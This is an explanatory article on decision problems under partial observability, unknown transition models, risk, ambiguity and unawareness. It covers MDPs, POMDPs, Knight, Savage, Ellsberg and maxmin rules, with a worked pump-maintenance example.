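# Partial observability and unknown transition models in AI decision problems

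## What is a decision problem, and what can an agent fail to know about it?

A decision problem is a situation in which an agent must choose among several actions whose value depends on facts outside its control. Decision theory, which philosophers, economists and statisticians share, studies which choices are reasonable in such situations. Researchers in operations research studied sequences of choices in the 1950s. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers later built on this work, especially in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from numerical rewards for their actions.

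A doctor who cannot see a tumour, but knows how it would respond to treatment, faces *partial observability*, meaning that the available observations do not determine what the situation is. A doctor who sees the tumour clearly but does not know what a new drug will do to it faces an *unknown transition model*, meaning that the doctor has not been given the probabilities of each action's outcomes. The distinction also matters for supervising AI systems, because a human supervisor often sees less of the work than the system does.

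### The parts of a decision problem

The *agent* makes the choices, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, which for a robot usually includes its own motors and sensors. An agent may still know a great deal about its environment, because the boundary depends only on what the agent can control.

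At each time step, the environment is in some *state* s, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an *action* a, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The *transition model* gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to s′. For any given state and action, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1. If one next state has probability 1, the result of the action is certain.

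An *observation*, o, is what the agent perceives at a given step. It may be the state itself or only partial information about it. Cassandra's *A Survey of POMDP Applications* gives the example of a bank of lifts, where the controller can detect from the buttons that somebody is waiting on the fourth floor but not how many people are. The *observation model* gives the probability of each observation given the state, Pr(o | s). Some definitions let it depend on the latest action as well, since an agent that stops to read a sign sees more than an agent that walks past it.

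After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. Rewards define the task, so the designer has to reward the result that matters. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

The *return* is the total reward of one run. When a run has no natural end that total can be infinite, and the usual cure is to discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

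G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a machine that earns 10 at every step forever has a return of 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, interpret the discounted total as the expected undiscounted total if the run had a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step.

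A *policy*, written π (pi), is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action or to a probability for each action. If the agent sees the state, the policy can be written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. If the agent doesn't see the full state, it may need its whole history of observations and actions, h, and the policy becomes π(a | h). The agent aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

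### The Markov decision process

These parts make up the standard model of repeated choice, the *Markov decision process* or MDP. It is written (S, A, T, R, γ), for the set of states, the set of actions, the transition model, the reward function and the discount factor. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra list only the first four and treat the discount as part of the agent's objective, while *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) includes the discount in the MDP.

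The name comes from the Markov property, which requires that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes this as a restriction on the state, not on the process. If a pump becomes more likely to fail the longer it has run, for example, "sound" is not a sufficient state, because two sound pumps with different hours of use have different chances of failing. "Sound, with 4,000 hours of use" may be enough, because it includes the part of the pump's past that affects what happens next.

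In an MDP, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain, the agent may be very uncertain about what an action will do, but it always knows its current state. The textbook chapter illustrates this with a robot that collects empty drinks cans and can tell whether its battery is high or low. If the robot searches for cans when its battery is high, the battery stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α. If it searches when its battery is low, the battery runs out with probability 1 − β and someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3, compared with 1 for each can. The robot can also wait for people to bring it cans or, when its battery is low, go back to recharge.

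A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent can't observe the state directly. It keeps the MDP's states, actions, transition model and rewards, and adds a set of possible observations and an observation model. The agent has to work out from its observations which state it is probably in.

### Three gaps in an agent's knowledge

In ordinary speech, "uncertain" can describe several different conditions. An outcome may be random with known odds, as with a fair die. The state may be hidden. Or the transition model may be unknown, so that the agent doesn't know the odds. Real problems often mix these. Kaelbling and colleagues open with a robot in an office building whose wheels sometimes overshoot and whose sensors sometimes misread a corridor as a corner, so it faces both random outcomes and a hidden state. But it has a map and knows how its wheels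 and sensors behave, so its transition model is known.

Each gap can also occur without the other two. The can-collecting robot, for example, faces only random outcomes. It reads its battery without error, and its designer has specified α and β. It cannot tell how the next search will end, but it knows everything about that search that can be known beforehand.

A state can be hidden even when nothing is random. An example is a small corridor from the same paper by Kaelbling and colleagues, changed so that every move is reliable. The corridor has four cells in a row. The third is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look alike. The agent starts in one of those three without knowing which, and moves east. If it sees the goal, it started in the second cell. If it doesn't, it is either in the second cell, having come from the first, or still in the fourth, against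 the end wall. After it moves east again, it knows exactly where it is, whether or not the goal appears. In the original version, a tenth of all moves go the wrong way, and the agent never reaches that certainty unless it sees the goal. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (2012) describes the general form of the reliable version, in which actions and observations follow fixed rules and only the starting state is uncertain, so an agent that knew the starting state could calculate every later one.

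An agent may not know the transition model even when the environment is deterministic and fully observable. For example, a room might have three lamps in plain view and three unlabelled switches, each wired to a different lamp. The wiring never fails and the agent always sees which lamps are lit, but at first it doesn't know what the left-hand switch will do. It can work out the wiring by pressing two switches, since the third must control the remaining lamp. To do this, it has to remember what happened after each press. Zhu (2026) makes the same point more generally in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, saying that in an unfamiliar environment the history stays useful even when the agent sees the full state, because past transitions reveal how the environment works.

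Zhu sorts the whole field by two questions: whether the agent observes the state and whether it knows the dynamics. Outcomes can be random whatever the answers, since a known transition model already contains the probabilities, and Zhu has no separate question about randomness. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* separates the model from the state slightly differently, by allowing a set of candidate models where an MDP or POMDP has exactly one. If the set contains only one model, the problem is an ordinary MDP when the agent sees the state and an ordinary POMDP when it does not.

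An agent with none of these gaps can still do badly. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* mentions Rubik's cube, which a person may be unable to solve even if they can see every face and know exactly what each turn does. They lack the computation needed to find a solution, rather than any fact about the cube.

### A pump that may be faulty

The running example is a small maintenance problem. Maintenance was among the first uses of the POMDP, and Cassandra's survey cites work on it from 1968 onwards. In that work, the state is the internal condition of a machine, and the actions are to operate, inspect, repair or replace the machine. The observations are weak evidence of that condition, because a machine whose parts are in order can still make a bad product for many reasons.

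In this example, an agent must decide whether to run a pump or replace it. The pump is either sound or faulty, and the agent cannot tell which from the outside. The figures are invented.

| Action | Pump is sound | Pump is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | −50 |
| Replace | 2 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the pump is faulty. Running it is then worth, on average,

10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p.

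Replacing the pump is worth 2 for any p, and running it is worth 10 − 60p. These are equal when p = 8/60, or about 0.133. The agent should run the pump if p is lower than that and replace it if p is higher.

The threshold is low because one breakdown loses as much as five good runs earn. At p = 0.2, the pump is four times as likely to be sound as faulty, but running it is still worth 10 − 12 = −2 on average. The agent should replace it, which is worth 2. An agent that assumed the most likely state would run the pump and do worse by 4 on average. Running the pump can also be the wrong choice when its average value is positive. At p = 0.15, running it is worth 1, which is less than the 2 from replacing it.

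The calculation so far does not specify where p comes from. One pump in five may already have a cracked seal, which is a hidden state. Or all the pumps may be in identical condition, with one in five breaking when it starts, from causes nobody can detect beforehand. That is a random outcome with known odds. For a single choice between running and replacing, the calculation gives −2 in both cases.

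Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, proves that for any finite number of turns, any POMDP can be redescribed as a deterministic one with all the uncertainty moved into the initial state. The new initial state in effect contains a list of every future throw of the dice. The agent could not tell the two environments apart by any sequence of actions and observations. The boundary between chance and hidden state therefore depends partly on how someone writes the problem down. Whether the agent can learn the missing fact before it has to choose does not depend on the description. For example, it can open the casing and find a cracked seal, but it has no way to read the list of future throws.

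### Why the remedy depends on the gap

Over many steps, an agent that sees the state and knows the model can find its best policy from one equation, in which V(s) is the highest expected return obtainable from state s:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the standard way to solve this equation, which starts with a horizon of one step and lengthens the horizon until the values stop changing by more than a small margin.

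This equation weights each random outcome by its probability, so an agent that knows the odds can choose the action with the best average result. If a plant has 100 pumps and one in ten will break for undetectable reasons, running them all earns 90 × 10 − 10 × 50 = 400 on average, against 200 for replacing them all. If one in five will break, running them all loses 200 on average, so replacing them is better. Further study of the pumps would not improve either choice, because the causes of failure can't be detected.

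If the state is hidden, the equation is still correct, but the agent does not know which s to look up. Inspecting helps because an agent that opens the casing can run the working pumps and replace the faulty ones, which it could not do by averaging. However, Cassandra points out that a machine produces nothing while it is dismantled, and that the cheapest inspections are usually the least thorough. When no single inspection can identify the state, the agent can keep a probability for each possible state and update it with every new observation.

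When the transition model is unknown, the agent does not know T itself. Suppose the plant installs a new make of pump with no service record. Opening the casing shows the pump's condition today but not how a month of running will change it. The agent has to learn that by *experimenting*, which means running pumps, noting what happens to them and estimating the odds from the results. Each pump that fails during these trials costs 50. Zhu adds that trials in the physical world are slow, may damage things and often cannot be restarted from the same conditions. If these drawbacks rule out trials, the agent must choose without odds, and decision theory has separate rules for that case.

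One action may do several of these jobs. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does both. Running a doubtful pump for a day earns or loses money, and the sound of the motor gives some evidence about the state of the seal. If the make is new, the day also adds to a service record that has few entries. An agent that counts only the day's expected earnings will undervalue running the pump, by an amount that depends on which facts the agent was missing.

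## How does decision theory classify problems by what is known of the outcomes?

An agent with a short service record for a pump has some evidence about the probability that the pump will fail, but does not know that probability. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have argued for a century about whether such an agent is in much the same position as a gambler with a fair die or closer to someone who knows nothing about the odds. They recommend different decision rules depending on the answer.

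### Knight's three kinds of probability

The classic division comes from an attempt to explain profit. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, argued that a firm that knows the odds of a loss can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of its bottles will burst and includes the loss in its price. Competition leaves no profit in bearing such a loss, so profit must come from ventures whose odds nobody can work out. To separate the two cases, Knight distinguished three kinds of probability by how people arrive at them.

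*A priori* probability comes from calculation. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can calculate that each face has a probability of one in six. Throwing it a few hundred thousand times to check would be pointless, because nobody would accept the count as evidence against the calculation.

*Statistical* probability comes from counting similar cases. An insurer cannot deduce from principles alone what proportion of buildings in a town will burn down in a year, so it counts past fires. The count is useful only if the buildings are alike in the ways that affect fire risk, so insurers divide buildings into finer classes and then adjust the figure for the peculiarities of each building.

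An *estimate* is a judgement about a case that belongs to no useful class. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory. Too few past decisions resemble this one for their results to be a useful guide. Knight insisted that the manufacturer makes two separate judgements, one about how the expansion will turn out and one about how far to trust that opinion. He also held that people act on their confidence in an opinion as much as on the opinion itself.

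Statistics and estimates differ only in degree, as Knight acknowledged. No two buildings are exactly alike, and hardly any business decision is entirely without precedent. One could tabulate the manufacturer's past forecasts and count how many came true. Twenty pumps of the same make are a reasonable class if they all did similar work. If they all pumped clean water and the next one will pump seawater, their record is a much weaker guide, and the engineer must partly rely on an estimate.

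Knight then called what people can measure "risk" and what they can't "uncertainty". By these definitions, the die and the fire insurance involve risk, and the factory involves uncertainty.

### Certainty, risk and ignorance

Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957) sorted individual decisions by what the agent knows about the outcomes. Under *certainty*, each action leads to one known outcome. Under *risk*, each action may lead to any of several outcomes, and the agent knows their probabilities. In the third class, the agent can list the outcomes but has no probabilities for them. Luce and Raiffa called this class "uncertainty", but *ignorance* is a clearer name, since people ordinarily use "uncertainty" for risk as well. Risk in this sense doesn't imply danger, so taking a free lottery ticket is a choice under risk even though the agent can't lose anything.

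The threefold list has no separate category for Knight's statistical kind. If 2 of the last 20 pumps of a certain make were faulty, an agent is somewhere between ignorance and risk. It does not know the fault rate, and rates of 0.05 and 0.2 both fit the data, since they would produce exactly two faulty pumps in a batch of 20 about 19% and 14% of the time respectively. But it can almost rule out a rate of 0.9. Statistical inference is a way of moving from ignorance towards risk, and 20 pumps are enough to move the agent only part of the way.

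Later classifications fill the gap. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) applies a five-level scale from work on physics to automated planning. At the first level, the outcome is completely certain, and at the second, the odds are known. At the third, the agent knows the possible outcomes but not their odds, which data can fully supply. At the fourth, even a large amount of data leaves part of the answer open, and at the fifth, no data would help. The paper counts the third level as risk. That is reasonable when data are plentiful, but it hides the difficulty of having to choose now, with 20 observations.

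Engineers and statisticians often use another pair of terms, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (Dent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the part that no experiment can reduce, such as the result of a single coin toss, and epistemic uncertainty as the part that study can reduce, such as whether the coin is fair. The pump record involves both. More records would narrow the range of plausible fault rates, but even a perfectly known rate of 0.10 would not reveal which pump will fail.

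### Rules for choosing without odds

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for an agent under ignorance. The pump problem illustrates them. Running the pump earns 10 if it is sound and loses 50 if it is faulty, while replacing it earns 2 either way. For now, the agent has no record.

*Maximin* means choosing the action with the best worst outcome. The worst outcome of running is −50 and the worst outcome of replacing is 2, so the agent replaces the pump. To use this rule, the agent only has to rank the outcomes from better to worse. But the rule ignores everything except the worst case, so the agent would still replace the pump even if a sound pump earned a million instead of 10.

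*Minimax regret* compares each action with the best one available in the same state. If u(a, s) is the value of action a in state s, the regret of a in s is

r(a, s) = max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s).

The agent chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. If the pump is sound, replacing it has a regret of 10 − 2 = 8. If it is faulty, running it has a regret of 2 − (−50) = 52. The agent again replaces the pump. This rule requires the sizes of the differences between outcomes as well as their order. Adding an option can also change the agent's choice between the existing ones, even if it does not take the new one. Suppose the agent can either replace the pump or run it at half speed, which earns 6 if the pump is sound and loses 3 if it is faulty. The largest regrets are 4 for replacing and 5 for half speed, so the agent replaces the pump. If it can also run the pump at full speed,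 the largest regrets become 8 for replacing, 5 for half speed and 52 for full speed, so it switches to half speed.

The *Hurwicz* rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes:

H(a) = α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome.

The weight α measures optimism on a scale from 0 to 1, and α = 0 gives maximin. Running the pump scores 60α − 50, which exceeds 2 only if α is above about 0.87. The agent cannot work out from the problem what α should be.

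*Equal weights*, also called the principle of insufficient reason, treats every state as equally probable. Running is then worth (10 − 50)/2 = −20, so the agent replaces the pump. The result depends on how someone divides up the states. If an engineer splits "faulty" into "cracked seal" and "worn bearing", the probability of a fault rises from one half to two thirds, although nobody has learned anything about the pump.

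### Two faulty pumps in twenty

All these rules assume the agent has no evidence, so none can use the fact that 18 of the last 20 pumps were sound. To use that record, the agent has to turn it into a fault rate or a range of fault rates. Running the pump is worth 10 − 60p on average, where p is the probability of a fault, so running is better when p is below 0.133.

The simplest method is to treat the observed proportion as the true rate. This *plug-in* estimate is 2/20 = 0.10. At that rate, running the pump is worth 4, so the agent runs it.

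A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for its beliefs before it sees the data, and updates it with the record. If it begins by treating every fault rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after k faults in n pumps its probability that the next pump is faulty is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Here that is 3/22, or 0.136, which is just above the threshold. Running the pump is worth 1.82 and replacing it is worth 2, so the agent replaces it.

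A third method keeps a range of fault rates. For 2 faults in 20 pumps, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.012 to 0.317. If the true rate were at the upper end, a batch of 20 would contain two or fewer faulty pumps only once in 40 times, and at the lower end it would contain two or more just as rarely. The agent can apply the rules for ignorance to the average result at each rate in this range. At a rate of 0.317, running is worth −9.0, so under maximin the agent replaces the pump. The largest regret is 11.0 for running, at the upper end, and 7.3 for replacing, at the lower end, so the agent also replaces the pump under minimax regret.

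| Method | Fault rate used | Running | Replacing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 0.10 | worth 4.0 | worth 2.0 | Run |
| Uniform prior | 0.136 | worth 1.8 | worth 2.0 | Replace |
| Maximin over the interval | 0.012 to 0.317 | worst value −9.0 | worst value 2.0 | Replace |
| Minimax regret over the interval | 0.012 to 0.317 | worst regret 11.0 | worst regret 7.3 | Replace |

The 95% level is a convention. A 50% interval calculated in the same way runs from about 0.048 to 0.187. Under maximin the agent still replaces the pump, but the worst regrets are now 3.2 for running it and 5.1 for replacing it, so an agent that minimises its worst regret would run it. More data would make the choice of interval and method matter less. With 100 faults in 1,000 pumps, the 95% interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.12, which is below the threshold, and the agent runs the pump under every method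 in the table.

### Savage's case against ignorance

The statistician Leonard Savage held that any reasonable agent must have probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he built on earlier work by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who had inferred people's probabilities from the bets they would accept. Suppose a plant manager can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a certain pump is faulty and a ticket in a 1,000-ticket lottery with the same prize. If 200 tickets win, she prefers the lottery. If only 50 win, she prefers to bet on the pump. At some number in between, she doesn't care which bet she has. If that number is 125, her probability of a fault is 0.125, and she can arrive at it without a service record, just by choosing between bets. Running the pump is then worth 2.5 to her, so she should run it.

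Savage proved that such probabilities exist for any agent whose choices satisfy a set of postulates. One postulate requires the agent to rank all its options consistently. Another is the *sure-thing principle*, which applies when two actions give the same result if some event happens. The agent should then choose between them by considering only the cases where the event does not happen. A further postulate requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent chooses to bet on. An agent that satisfies all the postulates chooses as if it had a single probability distribution and maximised expected *utility*, the value of an outcome to that agent.

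If Savage is right, decisions under ignorance become decisions under risk, because the agent's own probabilities take the place of the unknown ones. Svetlova and van Elst (2012), in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, observe that Savage's theory removes Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty and leaves open where the probabilities come from.

The answer to that open question determines whether the agent replaces the pump. The uniform prior gave 0.136, so the agent replaced it. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for an agent with little information, puts more weight on fault rates near 0 and 1. It gives 2.5/21 = 0.119, so the agent runs the pump. Both agents are coherent in Savage's sense, and his postulates give no reason to prefer one to the other. Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, goes further and argues that Bayesian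 reasoning cannot represent an absence of data. For example, an agent that adopts the uniform prior to express ignorance commits itself to the definite belief that there is a 50% chance most pumps of this make are faulty.

The demand for a complete ranking is also questionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry gives the example of choosing between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. It isn't obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank these. The demand is easier to accept when the options are similar, as they are with investment portfolios and in the pump problem.

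### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known challenge to Savage is a simple game. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the player can choose between bets that pay $100 or nothing:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
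| I | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| III | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| IV | 0 | $100 | $100 |

People often prefer bet I to bet II, and also bet IV to bet III. No probabilities can account for both preferences. The first requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). Together, the preferences also violate the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV, so the payoff on yellow should not affect either choice.

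The rules for ignorance don't explain the pattern either. Every bet has the same best and worst outcome, so a player who used maximin or the Hurwicz rule on those outcomes would have no preference. The two choices have the same regrets, so minimax regret cannot explain the change of preference.

Ellsberg's explanation was that the player is in neither condition. The player knows that red has a probability of exactly 1/3 and that black has a probability between 0 and 2/3. Ellsberg used the word *ambiguity* for the quality of the player's information about the odds. A choice is ambiguous when several probability distributions remain reasonable and the player can't confidently settle on one. This can happen when the sample is small, when information is plentiful but unreliable, or when experts disagree.

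Ellsberg reported the answers people gave him, not the results of a controlled experiment. Still, many of these people kept to their choices after he explained the conflict with the postulates, and he wrote that Savage was among them. But in later experiments, described in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve measured when people were indifferent between the risky and the ambiguous bets, and found aversion to ambiguity only as a secondary effect. In *The Description/Experience Gap in the Case of Uncertainty*, Arlo-Costa, Dutt and colleagues (2011) found that people avoid ambiguity when they read a description of the bets, but choose differently when they learn about them through limited sampling, which is closer to the situation of an engineer with a service record.

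Ellsberg proposed a rule that mixes the best estimate with the worst reasonable case:

index(a) = ρ × estimated value of a + (1 − ρ) × lowest reasonable expected value of a,

where ρ (rho) is the agent's confidence in its estimate. For the pump, the plug-in estimate makes running worth 4, and the worst case in the 95% interval is −9.0. The agent runs the pump only if ρ is above about 0.85.

He anticipated the objection that the rule counts the bad possibilities twice, since the estimate already includes them at their proper weight. His practical answer was that when the estimate rests on little evidence, the rule leads to actions whose expected value depends less on whether the estimate is right. He also recognised that the rule tends to favour familiar actions over new ones, because people usually know more about the odds of what they already do.

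### Maxmin expected utility and the smooth model

Economists later turned aversion to ambiguity into formal theories. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), replaced Savage's single distribution with a set C of distributions. The agent values an action a by its lowest expected utility across the set:

V(a) = min over P in C of E_P[u(a)].

Here E_P[u(a)] is the expected utility of a under the distribution P. The rule ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over the distributions in C, whereas simple maximin ranks it by its worst outcome. For the urn, C contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black a probability from 0 to 2/3. With the prize worth 1, the lowest expected utility is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent prefers bet I to bet II. The lowest expected utility is 2/3 for "black or yellow"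 and 1/3 for "red or yellow", so the agent also prefers IV to III. The earlier calculation of the worst case over the pump's confidence interval applied this rule, with the interval as C.

An agent that uses this rule can gain from hedging. A player who is free to pick the colour can toss a fair coin to decide between betting on black and betting on yellow. If the urn has b black balls, the chance of winning is then ½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90 = 1/3. This does not depend on b, so the coin toss removes the ambiguity.

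Taking the minimum gives great influence to whichever distribution in the set is the most extreme. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji avoided this in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005). Their agent has a probability μ (mu) for each plausible distribution, and values an action by

V(a) = Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(a)]),

where the sum runs over the distributions P that the agent considers possible, and φ (phi) is an increasing function that describes its attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the agent behaves as Savage requires. If φ curves downwards, so that each further gain in expected utility adds less than the last, the agent dislikes ambiguity. As the curve becomes more extreme, the model approaches maxmin.

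For example, suppose the player thinks it equally likely that the 60 balls are all black or all yellow, and let φ be the square root. Betting on red scores √(1/3) = 0.58, while betting on black scores ½ × √(2/3) + ½ × 0 = 0.41. Betting on "black or yellow" scores √(2/3) = 0.82, while betting on "red or yellow" scores ½ × √(1/3) + ½ × 1 = 0.79. The player therefore makes the same choices as many of Ellsberg's respondents, even while assigning a probability to every composition of the urn.

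A Bayesian would average all those probabilities, which gives black a probability of 1/3 and removes the agent's preference for red. Wong and Wang (1993), in *Qualitative Measures of Ambiguity*, note that Savage had dismissed ambiguity as second-order probability (a probability about probabilities).

### Inconsistent choices over time

Bayesians also argue that an agent averse to ambiguity will make plans and then abandon them. Suppose a maxmin agent holds bet III, "red or yellow". It prefers bet IV, "black or yellow", and pays a small fee to switch. Someone then draws the ball and reveals only whether it is yellow.

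If the ball is yellow, both bets pay, and the agent has spent the fee for nothing. If it isn't yellow, the agent updates every distribution in its set. The probability of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3. The worst case is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent pays a second fee to get bet III back. Either way, it would have done better to keep its original bet. This sequence of trades provides a reason why people who choose as Ellsberg's respondents did should do worse in the long run, though Ellsberg had seen no obvious one.

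The agent could look ahead and refuse the first exchange, but then it would sometimes pay to avoid free information. If it must commit to bet IV before the draw, its worst-case chance of winning is 2/3. If it will hear whether the ball is yellow before choosing, it knows it will end up with bet III, whose worst-case chance is only 1/3. The agent could instead make a plan at the start and keep to it, but then it would have to act against its later preferences.

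In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed instead restricting the sets of distributions that an agent may use. The agent has a range of plausible chances that the ball is not yellow, and another range of plausible chances that a ball is red if it is not yellow. The set must include every combination of the two. This makes the agent's choices consistent over time. In the urn, however, both chances range from 1/3 to 1, so the set must include a distribution in which red has a probability of only 1/9. The agent therefore has to set aside the one thing it knew for certain, that 30 of the 90 balls are red. Robust Markov decision processes, in which an agent guards against the worst transition model in a set, often rely on a similar restriction.

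The Bayesian argument is therefore strongest when an agent makes a series of connected choices and learns along the way, and much weaker for a one-time decision, such as whether to run a pump today.

### Small worlds and missing outcomes

Savage did not think his theory suited every decision. He distinguished *small worlds*, in which an agent can list the relevant states and consequences and think them through in advance, from *large worlds*, in which it cannot. He thought even planning a picnic was too large a problem for his method to handle in full. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, report that he considered it "ridiculous" to apply expected utility to large worlds.

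Benk and Sokol use the distinction to criticise research on how far people should trust AI advice. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail who asks an AI tool for advice as a storm approaches. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is injured. Testing whether the tool can identify the shorter path is a small-world problem with a correct answer. The hiker also has to decide whether to wait, turn back or find shelter, which the tool's accuracy about distances does not settle.

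In the hardest large-world problems, the list of outcomes is incomplete, which economists call *unawareness*. Svetlova and van Elst distinguish it from ambiguity, in which the agent knows what might happen but not how probable it is. They trace the idea partly to the economist George Shackle, who objected to using probabilities because they must add up to 1 over a complete list of outcomes. If someone divides all the probability among five outcomes and then thinks of a sixth, they must lower the probability of some of the first five to give the sixth any.

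The pump problem shows how much a missing outcome can matter. With a fault rate of 0.10, running the pump is worth 4. Suppose that this make can also leak oil into the water supply, an outcome worth −500, and that nobody at the plant has thought of this. If a leak happens in 2% of runs and the original outcomes share the other 98%, running the pump is worth 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 500 = −6.08. An agent using the cautious maximin rule would also have missed the leak, because it would have considered only the listed outcomes, the worst of which was −50.

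Bayes' rule cannot add the leak to the list either, since it only moves probability among possibilities the agent has already considered. In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that an agent that discovers a new possibility should keep the relative odds of the old ones. If the agent gives the leak a probability of 0.02, a sound pump remains nine times as likely as a faulty one, with probabilities of 0.882 and 0.098. The rule does not determine the leak's probability, and the agent can apply it only once it knows that leaks are possible.

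Other theories try to detect unawareness from choices made beforehand. Svetlova and van Elst describe work in which agents choose between menus of future options, and economists infer from those choices which future situations the agents have in mind. A plant manager might pay extra to lease a pump that she can return at any time, even though she can't name a reason she would. Her payment suggests that she expects something that isn't on her list, and it puts a price on flexibility. But she can't use it to assign a probability to the leak or to include the leak's cost in her decision to run the pump.

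## How do AI and reinforcement learning classify the same problems?

Decision theory classifies problems by what an agent knows about the outcomes of a single choice. AI researchers have to build the agent, so they also ask what it can see, whether the situation will change while it is thinking, and who else is acting. Helmert (2026) lists such properties for students in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, explaining that different kinds of environment usually need different algorithms.

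### Seven properties of an environment

The best-known list comes from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of its first edition, named five properties. The fourth edition has seven, which Alex's Notes' *Task Environments*, an online summary, sets out with examples:

| Property | Usually easier | Usually harder |
|---|---|---|
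| What the agent observes | All of the state (crossword) | Part of it (poker) |
| Number of agents | One (sudoku) | Several (chess) |
| Next state | Fixed by state and action (crossword) | Not fixed (driving) |
| Link between choices | None (sorting parts on a conveyor belt) | Each affects later ones (chess) |
| While the agent thinks | Nothing changes (crossword) | The situation changes (driving) |
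| States, time and actions | Discrete (chess) | Continuous (driving) |
| How actions work | Known (solitaire) | Unknown (a new video game) |

The first and last rows matter most here. An environment is partially observable if the agent's sensors are noisy or miss part of the state. It is effectively fully observable, however, if the sensors detect everything relevant to the choice of action, and what is relevant depends on how the agent is scored. For example, an agent needs to see the back of a pump only if its score depends on the pump's paintwork.

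In a known environment, the agent knows the outcome of every action in advance, or the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A known environment can therefore be unpredictable. Backgammon, for example, is a known environment because the players know the odds of each dice roll.

Russell and Norvig's examples show that an environment can be partially observable with known rules, or fully observable with unknown rules. A solitaire player knows all the rules but can't see the face-down cards. Someone starting a new video game may see the whole map but not know what the buttons do. The video game player could learn this from a rulebook, but the solitaire player couldn't use one to find out what the hidden cards are.

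"Known" describes the agent's knowledge, not the environment. The same video game is unknown to a beginner and known to an expert, although its code is identical for both. *Designing Agents*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, distinguishes an agent's knowledge from its designer's, and gives the thermostat as an example of an agent whose designer may have done most of the work. A thermostat contains no model of how a heater warms a room, but its designer used one to choose a simple rule for switching the heater on and off.

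Not everyone treats an unknown transition model as a property of the problem. The 1995 list did not include it, and neither does Helmert's, where learning is one of three methods of solving a problem. The other two are writing a program for that problem alone and giving a description of it to a general solver. It makes sense to separate the method from the problem because people often use learning even when the rules are known. DeepMind's AlphaZero had the rules of chess and still learned to play by training on games against itself. But an unknown model does rule out some methods. The beginner at the video game, for example, has no description to give to a general solver.

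### Two questions and four kinds of problem

Zhu uses the same two properties to relate fields that are usually taught separately. Zhu puts all problems with unknown dynamics under one heading. Dividing them by whether the agent sees the state gives four cells:

| | Transition model known | Transition model unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the state | Dynamic programming and optimal control, in an MDP. Example: the can-collecting robot | Reinforcement learning and system identification, in an MDP without its transition model. Example: a new video game with the whole map on screen |
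| State is hidden | Filtering and POMDP planning. Example: solitaire | Learning in a POMDP. Example: a new make of pump in a sealed casing |

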